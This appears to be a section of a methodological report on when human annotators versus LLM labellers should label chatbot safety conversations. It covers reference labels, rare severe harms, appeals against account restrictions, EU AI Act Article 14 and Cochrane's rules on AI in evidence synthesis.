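People should decide what the categories mean, because checking labels can't add a category that the codebook lacks. In the study of Indian policy interviews, experts who started from GPT-4's list of topics ended with far fewer topics than those who worked unaided. But *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* found that LLMs can improve a codebook when experts guide them.

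That result is a good reason to let a model draft definitions, find contradictions and propose examples, but not to let it decide whether dangerous dieting advice counts as harm. That decision depends on what the safety team wants to know. The team could delegate more if an outside body had already fixed the categories, as with standard diagnosis codes, or if people who had listed the categories without the model's help found nothing missing from its list.

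When the codebook doesn't determine a conversation's label, choosing one means writing a new rule, so the person responsible for the codebook should make that choice. People make these choices inconsistently, as the Swedish coders did, and a model might well apply a rule more consistently. A person can write the rule once, and the model can then apply it to all 20,000 conversations. Once the model and new annotators have applied the rule the same way to new cases, people no longer need to read every case of that kind.

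### Reference labels and scores for AI models

Reference labels should come from people who can't see the model's answers, because audits and statistical corrections carry any mistake in those labels into the results. If annotators see the model's suggestions, they can adopt them and inflate its measured accuracy, as happened when Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against people who had seen its labels.

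People can be worse at labelling than the model they are supposed to check. In Imamovic and colleagues' study of TED talks, LLMs agreed better with a senior researcher than the students did with one another. This was known only because the researcher had labelled 440 sentences. The finding supports using a few careful labels from a qualified person instead of many from students, but not judging the model against its own labels.

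A team can do without human reference labels when an outside fact, such as a laboratory result or a court record, settles the question. It can also reuse an old reference set as long as the codebook and the kind of data stay the same and nobody has used the set to improve the prompt.

Labels used to score an AI model need particular care if the same model, or a closely related one, assigns them. A chatbot that treats a dangerous dose as safe will recommend it, and a labeller built on the same model may pass the advice for the same reason. Suppose chatbots A and B each give harmful advice in 5% of conversations, and B is closely related to the labeller. The labeller finds 80% of A's harmful conversations but only 60% of B's, and it wrongly flags 3% of the harmless conversations from each. It then flags 6.85% of A's conversations and 5.85% of B's. B appears safer by one percentage point, and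 labelling more conversations won't remove the gap.

Human graders are slow, and a tired one may penalise a good answer that a strong model would recognise. Using an LLM labeller from another company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but that labeller may still make the same mistakes as the chatbot. The team could drop human grading where a program can check the answer, for example by running the chatbot's code. Otherwise, people would need to grade a sample of each chatbot's answers so that the team can correct each score separately, because one pooled correction would leave the false gap between the scores in place.

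### Rare and severe harms

Reading at random is a poor way to find rare cases, even where a single miss could be a disaster and the case for human attention seems strongest. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 harmful conversations contain advice that could kill someone, and the model misses four of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, people would have to read about 53% of the unflagged conversations, which is over 9,800 conversations and 327 hours of work. If they wrongly flagged 1% of what they read, they would also add nearly a hundred false alarms.

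Models should therefore do most of the searching for severe cases, including a second model with a low threshold. People should confirm what the models find and decide how to respond. People should also collect known severe cases from other sources, such as user complaints, to test the search. If the models find all 60 cases in such a test, the rule of three puts their miss rate below about 5%. This holds only for cases like those in the test, so the test shouldn't use cases the same models found. If the models also raise few false alarms, people could confirm a sample of the less serious flags instead of all of them.

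### Categories that record differing views

A label that records how a reader reacts to a piece of advice is a fact about that reader, so a model can only predict it. Omar and colleagues consider their main replacement test insufficient for studies of how people's views differ, and they propose testing each group of annotators separately.

Human panels have faults too, because paid annotators don't represent the public and some groups are hard to recruit. A model's prediction for a missing group could therefore be more informative than an answer from people outside it. A team might use such predictions if they matched the labels given by every relevant group on new items, and if the published results called them predictions. The team would still need to collect human labels again from time to time, since people's views change.

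### Decisions about a person

If the company restricted the account of every user in a flagged conversation, it would restrict 570 of 1,370 accounts by mistake. If a reviewer had to approve each restriction and caught half of the false flags, 285 people would still lose access wrongly.

The better argument for human authority is that the user may know something that isn't in the conversation. A nurse whose account was suspended after she asked about lethal doses for a training course can explain this to someone who can restore it. The company also needs a person to be accountable for the decision, because a model can't be.

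However, a decision-maker who is less accurate than the model harms people with every mistaken override, and those people have no reason to care that a human made the mistake. This is a serious objection to human control when the conversation contains all the relevant facts. The company could respond by letting the model's label stand for minor, temporary actions and giving people authority over appeals and any action that is hard to reverse. Before relaxing human control further, it should check that the law allows it, that users know how to appeal, and that the people who hear appeals do overturn wrong decisions.

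### What two sets of rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 14*, which deals mainly with authority, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and border control. Labelling job applications to decide who gets an interview would therefore be high-risk, but labelling texts for a published total usually would not.

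Evidence synthesis combines the results of many studies, and sorting those studies is a form of labelling. In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, October 2025), Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research, and three partner bodies hold authors responsible for their use of AI. A month later, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025) set stricter terms for rapid reviews, which trade some thoroughness for speed.

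| | EU rules for high-risk systems | Cochrane and its partners | Cochrane rapid reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they bind | Providers of the systems and organisations that use them | Authors who publish reviews with these bodies | Authors of Cochrane rapid reviews |
| What people must be able to do or actually do | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Oversee the AI, justify its use and report any AI that makes or suggests judgements | Verify all AI outputs and make the final decisions |
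| Full automation of a step | Not ruled out by Article 14 itself | Not expressly ruled out, but AI needs human oversight | Ruled out |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | October 2025 | November 2025 |

The EU dates come from an amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

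Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which it calls automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little. An explicit warning about anchoring barely changed how often six analysts agreed with a model, though that test was too small to settle the matter. The Act also calls for suitable interface tools, so a provider could also hide the output until the person has recorded a judgement.

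Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Both people check a match that the system proposed, so their checks are not independent of its output, and they can easily accept the same convincing mistake. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

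In presenting Cochrane's stricter rule, Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight is fallible too. They cite research in which up to 50% of the data elements that people extracted contained errors. For AI, they cite a median of 14% incorrect extractions (range 4% to 31%). The figures come from different studies, so they don't allow a fair comparison, and they don't show that a human check will always help. They still rule out full automation because it could introduce errors and bias and make a review less transparent, and therefore harder to trust and reproduce. They add that an AI tool can't be accountable for its errors. Under this rule, a fully automated pipeline like *AutoAnalysis* couldn't produce a Cochrane rapid review.

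The same guidance encourages a better use of AI, which is to check work that one person has already done. According to the joint statement, a single reviewer screening abstracts wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies. An AI tool could re-examine the abstracts the reviewer excluded, so the reviewer would judge each one before seeing the tool's suggestion.

Verifying everything also takes a lot of human time. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) describes a test in which eight LLMs extracted hundreds of thousands of data points in less than an hour combined, while a human coder would have needed an estimated 6,500 hours or more. Accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable, so checking every variable equally would waste much of the human time on those the LLMs extract accurately.

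Cochrane guidance from March 2026 separates acceptable uses of AI from those that need human verification and those that are inappropriate, according to the trade publication Knowledgespeak. A table reproduced by Cochrane still requires human verification even when an LLM only suggests questions for a review. Knowledgespeak also reports that Cochrane is testing AI tools against two human reviewers on about 15 review updates, with performance thresholds set in advance. Good results would be a sound reason to relax the verification requirement for particular steps, though 15 reviews are too few to reveal rare failures.

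### Choosing between coding, review and audits

The procedure below is for deciding whether each use of the labels needs full independent coding, targeted review with audits, or only audits of the model's labels. A team should apply it separately to categories or groups where the model's error rates differ.

1. If the labels will record people's own views, score an AI model or serve as reference labels, use full independent coding on as many items as the result requires.
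2. For any other use, have people independently code a random audit sample. If the model misses too much for the purpose, or its labels don't make the estimate more precise than human labels alone, use full independent coding.
3. If the model passes and the team will publish only totals or trends, use model labels with audits alone, and correct the totals with the audit sample.
4. If someone will act on individual labels, estimate for each group of items whether review would prevent more costly errors than it creates. Review the groups where it would and audit the rest. If there are no such groups, use audits alone.
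5. If a label leads to a decision about a person, also give someone the authority and time to overturn it, however the team produced the label.

The safety team uses its labels for several purposes, and the parts of labelling that people should keep vary with the purpose. The hours are based on an assumed two minutes per reading and exclude adjudication.

| Use | Assignment | What people do | Time |
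|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the share of harmful conversations | Model labels with audits alone | Two people independently code a random 500 | 33 hours |
| Find harmful conversations so that engineers can fix the chatbot | Targeted review with audits | One person reads the 1,370 flagged conversations and 1,000 that a second model selects | 79 hours, plus the audit |
| Find harmful conversations in Hindi | Full independent coding | Two people code all 2,000 | 133 hours |
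| Compare the chatbot with a rival | Full independent coding of samples | Two people code a random 500 from each chatbot | 67 hours |
| Record which advice upsets different groups of users | Full independent coding of a sample | Five people from each group label 300 conversations | 50 hours per group |

With 500 correct reference labels and the best weighting, the 95% interval for the published share extends about 1.4 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If a decision depends on whether the share is 5% or 5.5%, the team needs a larger sample. In the comparison with a rival, with 500 human labels for each chatbot and prevalence near 5%, only a difference of about 2.7 points or more would be statistically significant.

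Targeted review gives better data than reviewing every conversation. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the wrong labels and changes 1% of the correct ones. Among the flagged conversations, the reviewer leaves 285 false flags in place and wrongly removes 8 true ones. The 1,000 conversations that the second model selects contain 150 of the 200 misses. The reviewer catches 75 of these misses and wrongly flags about 9 harmless conversations.

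| | Errors left | Harmful conversations found | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 770 | 800 | None |
| Targeted review | 427 | 867 | 79 hours |
| Review of all 20,000 | 577 | 892 | 667 hours |

The full review finds 25 more harmful conversations but takes another 588 hours and adds about 175 false flags. If those 25 matter enough, the team could spend some of the saved time on a wider search with the second model. The team could also require two people to agree before clearing a flag. If the two made mistakes independently, they would almost never clear a true flag, but would remove only about 143 of the 570 false ones.

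People need to code every Hindi conversation because the model finds only 40 of the 100 harmful ones. If a later model found 80 with the same specificity, it would flag 137 Hindi conversations. Reading those and auditing 300 of the others would take about 15 hours instead of 133.
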